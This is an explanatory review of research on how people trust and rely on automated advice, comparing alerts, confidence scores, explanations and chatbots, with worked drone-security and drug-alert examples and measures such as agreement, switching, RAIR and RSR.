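# How Explanations, Citations and Conversation Shape Trust in Automated Systems Compared with Alerts

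## What trust in a system is and how it is measured

Automated systems advise people in cockpits, hospitals, banks and control rooms, and chatbots now advise the general public on almost any subject. Some give only a warning or a number, while others explain their advice, cite sources for it or discuss it with the user. Researchers who study trust in automation examine what people believe about such systems, when they act on the advice, and how well those beliefs and actions match the system's actual accuracy. Any comparison of simple and rich interfaces raises the question of whether the added material helps people tell good advice from bad or only makes them more willing to accept it.

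An operator might be monitoring the radio network of a drone fleet when detection software picks out a burst of traffic that could be a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network until ordinary messages cannot get through. The software could show an alert, such as a red banner, which signals that something needs attention but gives no reasons. It could show a probability of attack, such as 87%. It could give an explained verdict, which includes the type of attack and the measurements that most influenced the verdict, such as the packet rate and the short gaps between packets. A cited answer would link the verdict to log entries and to a published description of that kind of attack. In a chat, the operator could ask why the burst got this label, or what label it would get at half the traffic, and get a reply in ordinary sentences. A bare recommendation is a plain statement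 that the burst is an attack, without explanation, sources or conversation, and experimenters often use one as the baseline.

All five presentations can rest on the same calculation. If the burst comes from a harmless software update, all five are wrong, but the operator may be more likely to notice the error with some than with others. The log entries let the operator check the output, that is, test it against evidence before acting on it. A well-written paragraph might also help the operator check, or it might only make a wrong label sound reasonable.

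### Attitude and action

Researchers have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to put oneself at risk, and as the risky act itself. In *Trust in automation*, a review that later work still draws on, Lee and See (2004) define it as the user's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the user feels about it.

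Trust leads to reliance through a chain that Lee and See took from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions. The drone operator believes that the software caught last month's attacks, so she trusts it, intends to act on its next verdict, and cuts off the suspect device. But in Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The operator may trust the software and still not act on its verdict because she has no time, because acting takes more effort than it seems worth, or because she is more confident in her own reading of the traffic. Lee and See keep the terms apart because workload and self-confidence also change behaviour, and a researcher who treats behaviour as trust will mistake their effects for effects of trust.

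Trust in a system can be too high as well as too low. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust can be right on average and still have poor resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces almost no difference in trust. Suppose the drone software is right 95% of the time about floods but 60% of the time about spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates a legitimate device. An operator who trusts it equally on both has trust with poor resolution. Trust can also be specific to one function or moment, or apply to the system as a whole.

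Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

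Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of resulting error in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI, or software that gives reasons for its outputs). In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect recommendation, as when the operator cuts off a harmless drone. In an omission error, a person misses something important because the system did not flag it. Research on alarms treats the corresponding behaviours as compliance (acting when an alert sounds) and reliance on silence (assuming that all is well when no alert sounds).

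Overreliance is not always a foolish decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones, which do. If all of a system's errors are random and it is more accurate than its user, the user does best by always following it, even though some of its advice will be wrong in ways nobody could have foreseen. Judging case by case is better only when some errors are systematic, for instance if the drone software mislabels every software update as a flood. An interface can help people tell right advice from wrong only when there is such a pattern to spot.

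### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. The short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though they may not act on that intention. The review warns that a trust score alone is not evidence of good judgement.

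People can act on advice from a source they rate poorly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 undergraduates discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant built on a large language model. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants saw the correct answer every time. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's own answer, and 61% of the group switched to its answer. Afterwards, the same people rated how likely they would be to follow such advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

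That gap exists, but it is smaller than it looks. Participants had felt unsure about the fifth question, and someone with little idea of the answer has little to lose by following an adviser they distrust. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. The assistant was also right in about half of these last conversations, so not every switch was overreliance.

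Convenience can have the same effect. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who doubted the accuracy of AI tools but used them heavily because they were private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one said. The students thought more highly of teaching assistants but seldom went to them, for fear of looking incompetent. Their accounts offer an explanation for both habits, which is that they trusted sources they judged competent but chose which to use based on access and embarrassment. Eight people's descriptions of their own habits cannot show how common this is.

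People may also report high trust but rely little on a system for a more ordinary reason, which is that questionnaires measure trust in the system in general, while each decision concerns one case. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person may trust an adviser and still conclude that a particular piece of advice is wrong. In their experiment, people who saw bare recommendations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7, a little above the midpoint. Yet when these people had started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, they took it only 30% of the time. A second group, which also saw explanations, took such advice 39% of the time but reported almost identical trust (4.40), so the questionnaire alone would not have shown a difference between the groups.

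It is hard to say how closely trust ratings track behaviour, even when a study has calculated the correlation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reported a correlation of r = .425 between trust ratings and following the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the reported correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions, so the pooled figure is weak evidence that either measure can substitute for the other.

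Ventura and colleagues tried to make ratings more informative by comparing them with the accuracy of the predictions being rated. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 AI predictions each about photographs of skin lesions and collected ratings of every prediction. The gap between each person's ratings and the accuracy of the predictions that person saw directly measures miscalibration. However, participants could barely distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so the three ratings may have captured a single general impression.

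### The advice experiment

Behaviour has to be measured separately. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes that everyday records show what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions. Researchers therefore set tasks with known answers and observe how advice affects people's choices.

The standard procedure, called the judge-advisor system, comes from research on human advisers. The participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind or matched what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues used 16 hotel reviews, each either genuine or fake. A participant labelled a review, read the system's label, and could then revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026)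 reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on the right advice, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

With this design, experimenters choose the error rate because they need enough wrong advice to study. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier with 86% accuracy but picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Participants also commit to an answer before seeing advice, which tends to reduce overreliance, as Ventura and colleagues note from earlier work. People who see the advice straight away, as most users outside a laboratory do, may therefore follow wrong advice more often than these experiments suggest. Most experiments also use novices, as did 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review.

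Researchers calculate several fractions from the two answers and the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists four of them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) come from Schemmer and colleagues.

| Measure | Number of cases in which | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | the final answer matches the advice | all cases |
| Switching | the person moves to the system's answer | cases in which the first answer differed from the advice |
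| RAIR | the person moves from a wrong answer to correct advice | cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice |
| RSR | the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice | cases with a right first answer and wrong advice |

Agreement is the loosest of the four measures because it counts every case in which the person already had the system's answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as a stricter measure. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right, but RAIR and RSR do. On their scales of 0 to 1, someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse, so a person must be able to tell right advice from wrong to score high on both.

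When a question has just two possible answers, the measures fit together exactly. Let W be the number of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice, and R the number with a right first answer and wrong advice. Then

Switching = (W × RAIR + R × (1 − RSR)) ÷ (W + R)

Switching goes up when people accept more good corrections, and it goes up just the same when they give up more right answers.

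### An example with counts

Suppose the drone operator labels 100 bursts of traffic as attack or harmless. The software is right on 80 of them, and she is right on 70 when working alone. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30. The software is right in 20 of those disagreements and she is right in 10. Assume that she never changes her answer when the software agrees with it. She then goes through the set with one of two interfaces, with the following invented results.

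| | Bare recommendation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects on good advice | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right answers she keeps against bad advice | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agreement | 81% | 91% |
| Switching | 11 of 30 (37%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| RAIR | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 75 |

With the chat, her agreement rises by ten points, but her accuracy stays the same because she corrects five more of her own mistakes and gives up five more right answers. A designer who looked only at agreement might report that the chat had increased her trust. An operator with perfect judgement in the 30 disagreements would accept all 20 good corrections and reject all 10 bad ones. Her agreement would be 90%, almost the same as in the chat, but she would get 90 answers right instead of 75.

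Accuracy can also be misleading. If the software had been right more often, the operator would have had more good corrections to accept and less wrong advice to reject, and the total could have been better despite the same drop in RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and system together outperform either alone. The operator does not meet this standard with either interface, since the software alone gets 80 right.

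Experimenters differ on how to count the ten bursts on which the operator's first answer and the system's advice are both wrong. Many count them as overreliance because the final answer matches wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or stuck to her own mistake. Under the traditional view, the operator overrelies in 13 of 20 cases with the bare recommendation and in 18 of 20 with the chat, and both totals include these ten bursts. Published rates of overreliance are therefore comparable only when the experimenters counted the same kinds of cases.

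*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment with the same pattern as the invented table. In it, 57 people saw 20 verdicts on possible attacks against drones, six of them wrong. Agreement was 0.74 among people who saw only the verdict, 0.86 among those who also had a dashboard of explanations and 0.89 among those who could chat. RSR fell across the same groups, from 0.57 to 0.29 to 0.11. Trust ratings were almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the chat (4.23), despite the difference in RSR. Each person's RSR was based only on the wrong verdicts they had first judged correctly, six at most, so individual scores are very noisy, but the drop across the three groups is large.

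## How people respond to alerts

The red banner gives the drone operator less information about a possible attack than the other four methods do. Attacks usually produce more packets per second than harmless traffic, but the ranges overlap, and a large software update can produce more than a cautious attacker does. A designer turns this measurement into a yes or a no by picking a threshold, and the banner appears only when the measurement is above it.

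### A threshold on uncertain evidence

Signal detection theory is the usual mathematical account of how people decide whether to act on an alert. Douer and Meyer (2019) use it in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, where they describe a detector by its threshold and its sensitivity. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average measurement for real events and the average for harmless ones. A detector with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two apart.

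Suppose 1% of bursts are attacks, and the software raises an alert for 95% of attacks and for 5% of harmless bursts. Out of 10,000 bursts, the operator can expect 95 alerts for attacks, 495 false alarms and 5 missed attacks.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 hits | 5 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct silences | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

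Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, or about 16%. When the software gives no alert, it is right in 9,405 of 9,410 cases, or about 99.95%. It classifies attacks and harmless bursts equally well, and most of its alerts are false only because harmless bursts outnumber attacks 99 to 1.

A designer can change this result by moving the threshold, but that reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both requires a more sensitive detector. If the measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, the software in the example has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.29. Lowering the threshold until it catches 99 of the 100 attacks would produce about 1,660 false alarms, and only 6% of alerts would be true. Raising it until the software catches 80 attacks would cut the false alarms to about 70 and make 53% of alerts true, but the other 20 attacks would trigger no alert.

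### When an alert is worth acting on

An alert that is probably false may still deserve a response. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, M the extra loss if the operator ignores a real attack, and N the cost of a needless response, such as cutting off a harmless drone. Ignoring the alert costs her p × M on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × N. Acting is therefore better when

M ÷ N > (1 − p) ÷ p = 495 ÷ 95 ≈ 5.2

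If a needless response costs $1,000, she should act on every alert as long as a missed attack would cost more than about $5,200, or 5.2 times as much. By the same formula, a missed attack would have to cost more than 99 times as much as a needless response to justify responding to a burst she knows nothing about, and more than 1,881 times as much for a burst the software did not flag. She should therefore ignore the alerts if the ratio is below 5.2, respond only to alerts if it is between 5.2 and 1,881, and respond to every burst if it is above 1,881.

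She could also check before acting. If a check always reveals whether the alert is correct, checking is better than ignoring the alert when the loss from checking is less than 16% of M, and better than acting at once when that loss is less than 84% of N. A slow, sceptical response can therefore be the best one, although an experimenter who measures response time will record it as weak compliance.

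Most operators have some evidence of their own, and Douer and Meyer give the rule for combining it with the alert. In the notation used here, the operator should act if what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless traffic, where

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (N ÷ M)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless response, the threshold for responding, β, is about 0.5 after an alert and 188 without one. A person should therefore respond to an alert unless their own evidence favours "harmless" by more than about two to one, and respond without an alert only if their evidence favours an attack by more than about 188 to one. The further apart a person sets these two thresholds, the more weight they give to the system.

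People adjust their judgments too little in response to an alert when the system is more accurate than they are. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into tall "defective" items and short "intact" ones, with the help of a red or green light. Some students could barely tell the rectangles apart (d′ = 1) but had a much more accurate light (d′ = 2.3). They should have moved their cutoff between tall and short by 3.9 standard deviations when the light changed, but they moved it by 2.0. The students and the light together achieved a d′ of 2.0, so the students would have done better by always following the light. Students who were more accurate than their light gave it almost exactly the right weight.

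### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer drew the distinction between compliance and reliance on silence in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A single measure of "use" would combine the two. An operator who relies on silence can attend to other work. An ideal operator would base compliance on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when the system is silent. In the example, she would be wary of the banner but trust its absence almost completely. False alarms should then weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence.

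Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that never erred. The third group's alert caught all 40 out-of-range values but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range values. The experimenters told people in advance which kind of error to expect.

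People with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to report the failure after a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with the perfect system and 0.91 seconds for people with no alerts. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people slow to act on true alerts or lead them to ignore alerts altogether. People in this experiment were mostly slow but still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they spent the extra time double-checking the gauge. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so the checking was unreliable. Misses did not reduce compliance, and people with the miss-prone system responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds.

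False alarms also changed what people did while the system was silent. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could have focused on the joystick and ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Instead, their tracking error before any alert averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with perfect alerts or no alerts. The miss-prone group, which had good reason to keep checking the gauge, averaged 182, and the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance.

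The experiment was small, with about eight people in each group, and the groups differed in more than the kind of error. People with the false-alarm-prone system heard 72 alerts in 80 trials, while those with the miss-prone system heard eight. Dixon and colleagues accept that the interruptions alone may have disturbed the tracking. They also suggest that false alarms are easier to notice. Someone who looks at the gauge after a false alarm sees the mistake at once, but a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. False alarms may therefore lower a person's opinion of the whole system more than misses do.

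*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found that false alarms and misses affected people differently even when both were equally visible, so noticeability can't fully explain the difference. In the study, 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3 and learned after every answer whether they had been right. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red or green cue preceded each grid. For two of the groups, the green "no threat" cue was correct 90% of the time, while the red cue was correct 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Students with the better red cue relied on the green cue, but students with the worse red cue gave the green one no weight, although it was just as accurate for them. In two other groups, making the green cue less accurate did not change compliance with the red one. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest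 that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them start looking for themselves.

In a larger experiment, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people flew a simulator while a second system signalled problems. Each person used a 90% reliable and a 60% reliable version of that system, and the errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. As Meyer's analysis predicts, more false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance on silence, and more misses reduced reliance on silence but not compliance. Lower trust accounted for the effect of false alarms on compliance but not for the effect of misses. People who notice misses may watch the raw data more closely without changing their attitude towards the system.

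False alarms may still have affected reliance on silence in this experiment. Half of the participants worked under high risk, and in a dissertation on the same data, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) reports that false alarms indirectly reduced that group's reliance on silence by lowering trust. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is good, but their effect on reliance on silence is less certain and may depend on how bad the alerts are and how much is at stake.

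### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses. People with the false-alarm-prone system were slower and less accurate at finding failures (a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone system). Both groups were less accurate than people without alerts (3.03), though the difference for the group with the miss-prone system was small enough to be due to chance.

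The ranking does not hold everywhere. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants image sequences taken along railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. In one experiment, 33 participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100, and misses lowered their ratings more than false alarms did. The average rating was 95.1 when the AI made no mistakes, 78.8 when it also highlighted an object such as a safety vest, and 65.3 when it missed someone.

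Most of that difference came from how dangerous the mistakes were. The rating was 38.3 when the AI missed someone on the tracks close to the train, but 80.1 when it missed someone far away and clear of the tracks. When Müller compared only mistakes away from the tracks, misses scored lower than false alarms if the person or object was near the train, but not if it was further off. Participants judged the AI by this danger even though they had been told in the instructions that it could not assess danger.

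Müller's participants rated a system with the original image beside the highlighted one, so they could easily see every mistake. They did not have to act on the system's output or do a second job at the same time. The students in the gauge experiment did both, and they had to work to find out whether an alert was false. The two results are compatible because a person may think less of a system that misses things and still perform better with it. A general rule that false alarms are worse than misses would also conflict with the cost calculation, in which the answer depends on M and N. For a train, a miss can cause a death, while a false alarm may cause only a delay.

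### Why doctors override most drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines and usual doses, and shows an alert if something conflicts. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

Doctors usually override drug allergy alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviews 69 articles, including a study of two large academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) reports a rate of 89.7% in 2013 for opioids, which set off more of these alerts than any other drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio,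 2026) reports that prescribers at one American centre overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. A rising override rate could mean that repetition weakened doctors' responses, but it could equally mean that the alerts became less relevant.

Override rates differ between hospitals. In a Korean emergency department, doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts, according to Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. In the Saudi data of *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, emergency-room doctors overrode only 21.9%. Some of the difference comes from what the alerts cover and how researchers define an override. Yoo and colleagues, for example, identified overrides with a program that looked for orders that had gone through unchanged. These figures don't apply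 to the alarms on bedside monitors. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for treating those alarms separately because they come from sensors and call for different actions.

An override shows that the doctor did not comply, but it is underreliance only if the alert was right, and many were not. Masud and colleagues found a definite match between the prescribed drug and the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of alerts. In the rest, the prescribed drug was different from the one in the allergy record. Allergy records are also unreliable. In the opioid study, 38.2% of the recorded reactions did not involve the immune system, and many were side effects such as an upset stomach. Some alerts also appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*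 describes an alert that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medicines if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

Severe reactions are also rare enough that most alerts would be false even with good software. At the hospital described in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, antimicrobial drugs caused 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures. If a detector had the drone software's 95% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, about one in 280 of its alerts would be correct. Patients with a recorded allergy face a higher risk than average, so a larger share of their alerts would be correct, but the low base rate would still reduce that share.

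Doctors often know something that the software does not take into account. One of the most common reasons they give for overriding an allergy alert is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a similar pattern for alerts about common painkillers in patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Earlier use does not prove that the drug is safe for the patient, but the doctors were clearly not dismissing every alert by reflex. The overall override rate was 37%, with no clear trend from 2020 to 2024.

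Some overrides follow the alert's advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of drug interaction alerts. The doctors wrote that they would monitor the patient as recommended in 33% of overrides, and that they would adjust the dose as recommended in another 27%. If they did what they wrote, about 60% of the overrides were a form of compliance.

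Other patterns suggest that doctors are somewhat selective. Yoo and colleagues found that doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts (56%) than residents (64%), contrary to the common belief that experienced doctors ignore alerts because they already know the answer. Légat and colleagues report that doctors are more likely to accept an alert for an exact match than one for a related class of drugs.

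It is much harder to establish whether doctors override the right alerts. Légat and colleagues found only one study that followed patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and harm was infrequent. This suggests that the overrides caused little harm overall, but it is weak evidence of good judgement. When true alerts are very rare, even a doctor who overrode every alert would seldom cause harm.

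### Browser warnings that most people obey

People do heed some warnings, such as those in web browsers. When a site appears to contain malicious software or to be trying to steal passwords, the browser covers the page with a warning. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 25 million of these warnings, which found that they protected users about 75–90% of the time.

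Earlier browser warnings mostly failed, and much of the change since then came from better design. In one experiment that Kaiser and colleagues describe, 79% of people heeded a warning that blocked the page, compared with 13% for a warning that didn't interrupt them. Interruption doesn't fully explain the contrast with hospitals, because the Korean emergency department displayed its alerts within the order form to avoid interrupting doctors, and they overrode fewer of them than is usual elsewhere. The difficulty of obeying probably matters too. Someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find the same thing on another site, whereas a doctor who accepts an alert still has a patient to treat and may have to find another drug. Web users also seldom have information of their own that would give them reason to doubt the warning.

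People may obey a warning without having judged the danger well. Kaiser and colleagues tested similar warnings for disinformation, first with 40 people in a laboratory and then with 238 online workers. Full-page warnings led many of them to look for another source, but neither their understanding of a warning nor their fear of harm explained its effect on their behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may have turned back because clicking through was a nuisance. If so, the same page would also drive people away from an honest site flagged by mistake.

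### What an alert leaves the user unable to judge

An operator who knows exactly how often her alerts are true still cannot tell which ones to believe, because the banner shows only that a measurement passed the threshold, not by how much. In the drone example, under the same bell curves, a burst just above the threshold has a 1% chance of being an attack, no higher than a burst picked at random. A burst whose measurement equals the average for attacks has a chance of about 69%. Both produce the same banner, and the 16% figure is an average over all bursts that trigger it.

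If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless response, she should act whenever the chance of an attack is above about 9%. If she could see how strong each alert was, she would respond to the stronger ones and ignore the weakest. With only the banner, she has to respond to all of them or none, unless she can find evidence elsewhere.

The banner also does not show what triggered it, which makes her own evidence harder to use. If she sees a high packet rate, that may be new support for the alert, or it may be the measurement that triggered it, in which case she is counting the same evidence twice. She may also know that one of the drones is installing a software update. Because the banner looks the same for every alert, she cannot tell from it whether the alert is about traffic volume, which the update would be a good reason to dismiss, or about a device using a false identity, which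 it would not.

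## How people use confidence scores and other numbers

If the red banner came with the probability of an attack, the drone operator could respond only to bursts above 9%, her cut-off when a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless response. Under the same bell curves, she would respond to about 83 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 bursts, and to 95 harmless bursts. Her mistakes would do as much harm as about 265 needless responses, compared with 545 if she responded to every banner.

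A designer could get the same result by moving the banner's threshold to 9%, but would have to know the operator's costs in advance. With a number, the operator can choose her own cut-off and lower it when a drone is carrying something valuable, or discount a middling score when she knows a software update is under way. These adjustments depend on the number meaning what it appears to mean.

### What makes a score calibrated

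A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. The score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct. For example, 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% should be correct. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident.

Suppose the operator labels 300 bursts with software that gives each burst one of three confidence scores. Working alone, she labels 70% of bursts correctly, whatever the score. A sensible rule would be to follow the software when its score is above 70% and use her own judgement otherwise.

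| Score on the screen | Bursts | Software correct, if the score is calibrated | Software correct, if it is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

Using the rule with the calibrated score, she labels 245 bursts correctly, more than she would by working alone (210) or by always following the software (235). With the overconfident score, she labels only 205 correctly, fewer than she would alone. She does worse because she accepts the software's labels on the bursts marked 80%, where the software gets 60 right and she would have got 70.

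The overconfident score is still useful because a higher score means a better chance of a correct answer. If she knew how much it exaggerated, she could follow the software only when the score was 95% and get 215 right. But a calibrated score can be useless. Software that marked all 300 bursts 78% would be calibrated if 235 of its labels were correct, but the score would not help her decide which labels to believe. Researchers therefore measure calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

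### Alarms with several levels

The graded alarm falls between the banner and the score, showing in a few levels how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. A typical version has a red alarm for probable problems and a yellow warning for possible ones. If there turns out to be no problem, a yellow warning may harm people's opinion of the system less than a red alarm would, since it only indicated that there might be one.

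*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students did sums under time pressure while deciding, from the alarm alone, whether to repair containers of a chemical. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. The alarms detected faults equally well, and each gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true. They differed in whether they showed these alerts in one, two or three colours.

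| Alarm | Colour | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so they should have acted only on alerts that were more likely true than false. With one colour, they should have ignored every alert, which would have led to about 29 mistakes. With two colours, acting only on red would have cut the mistakes to about 17. Students made fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed about as many faults as before.

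Even a perfect decision-maker could not have used the third colour to get below 17 mistakes, because an amber alert was no better than a coin toss. The colour probably helped by showing students which alerts they could safely ignore. Wiczorek and her co-authors suspect that students treated amber like green, in which case a one-colour alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well. The students had also practised with feedback, and the experimenters had told them how often each colour was right, which users of a new alarm may not know.

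An earlier experiment supports this. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) concluded that people with likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones, especially when they are busy.

### A calibrated score that did not improve decisions

Matching reliance more closely to a system's accuracy does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, the workers could switch to a model's prediction. Half of them saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores closely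 matched the outcomes.

Without a confidence score, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence. Seeing the score made them switch more often when confidence was above 80%, even in a version of the task where they had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. The score led people to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

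The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. On average, the workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the score was low, the operator in the earlier example could rely on her own judgment, which was 70% accurate, but these workers also found the low-scoring cases hard, so their own judgment was no better than the model's. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already, so its advice could change few of their answers.

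Some workers also knew the person's marital status, which the researchers had withheld from the model. Knowing it didn't noticeably help them, but the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83%) as with it (84%). The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### What people infer from a chatbot's text

Chatbots usually give no score, so people have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those judgements with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Its 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

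The researchers measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Most of what the models' probabilities showed about likely errors was missing from the explanations or went unnoticed by readers.

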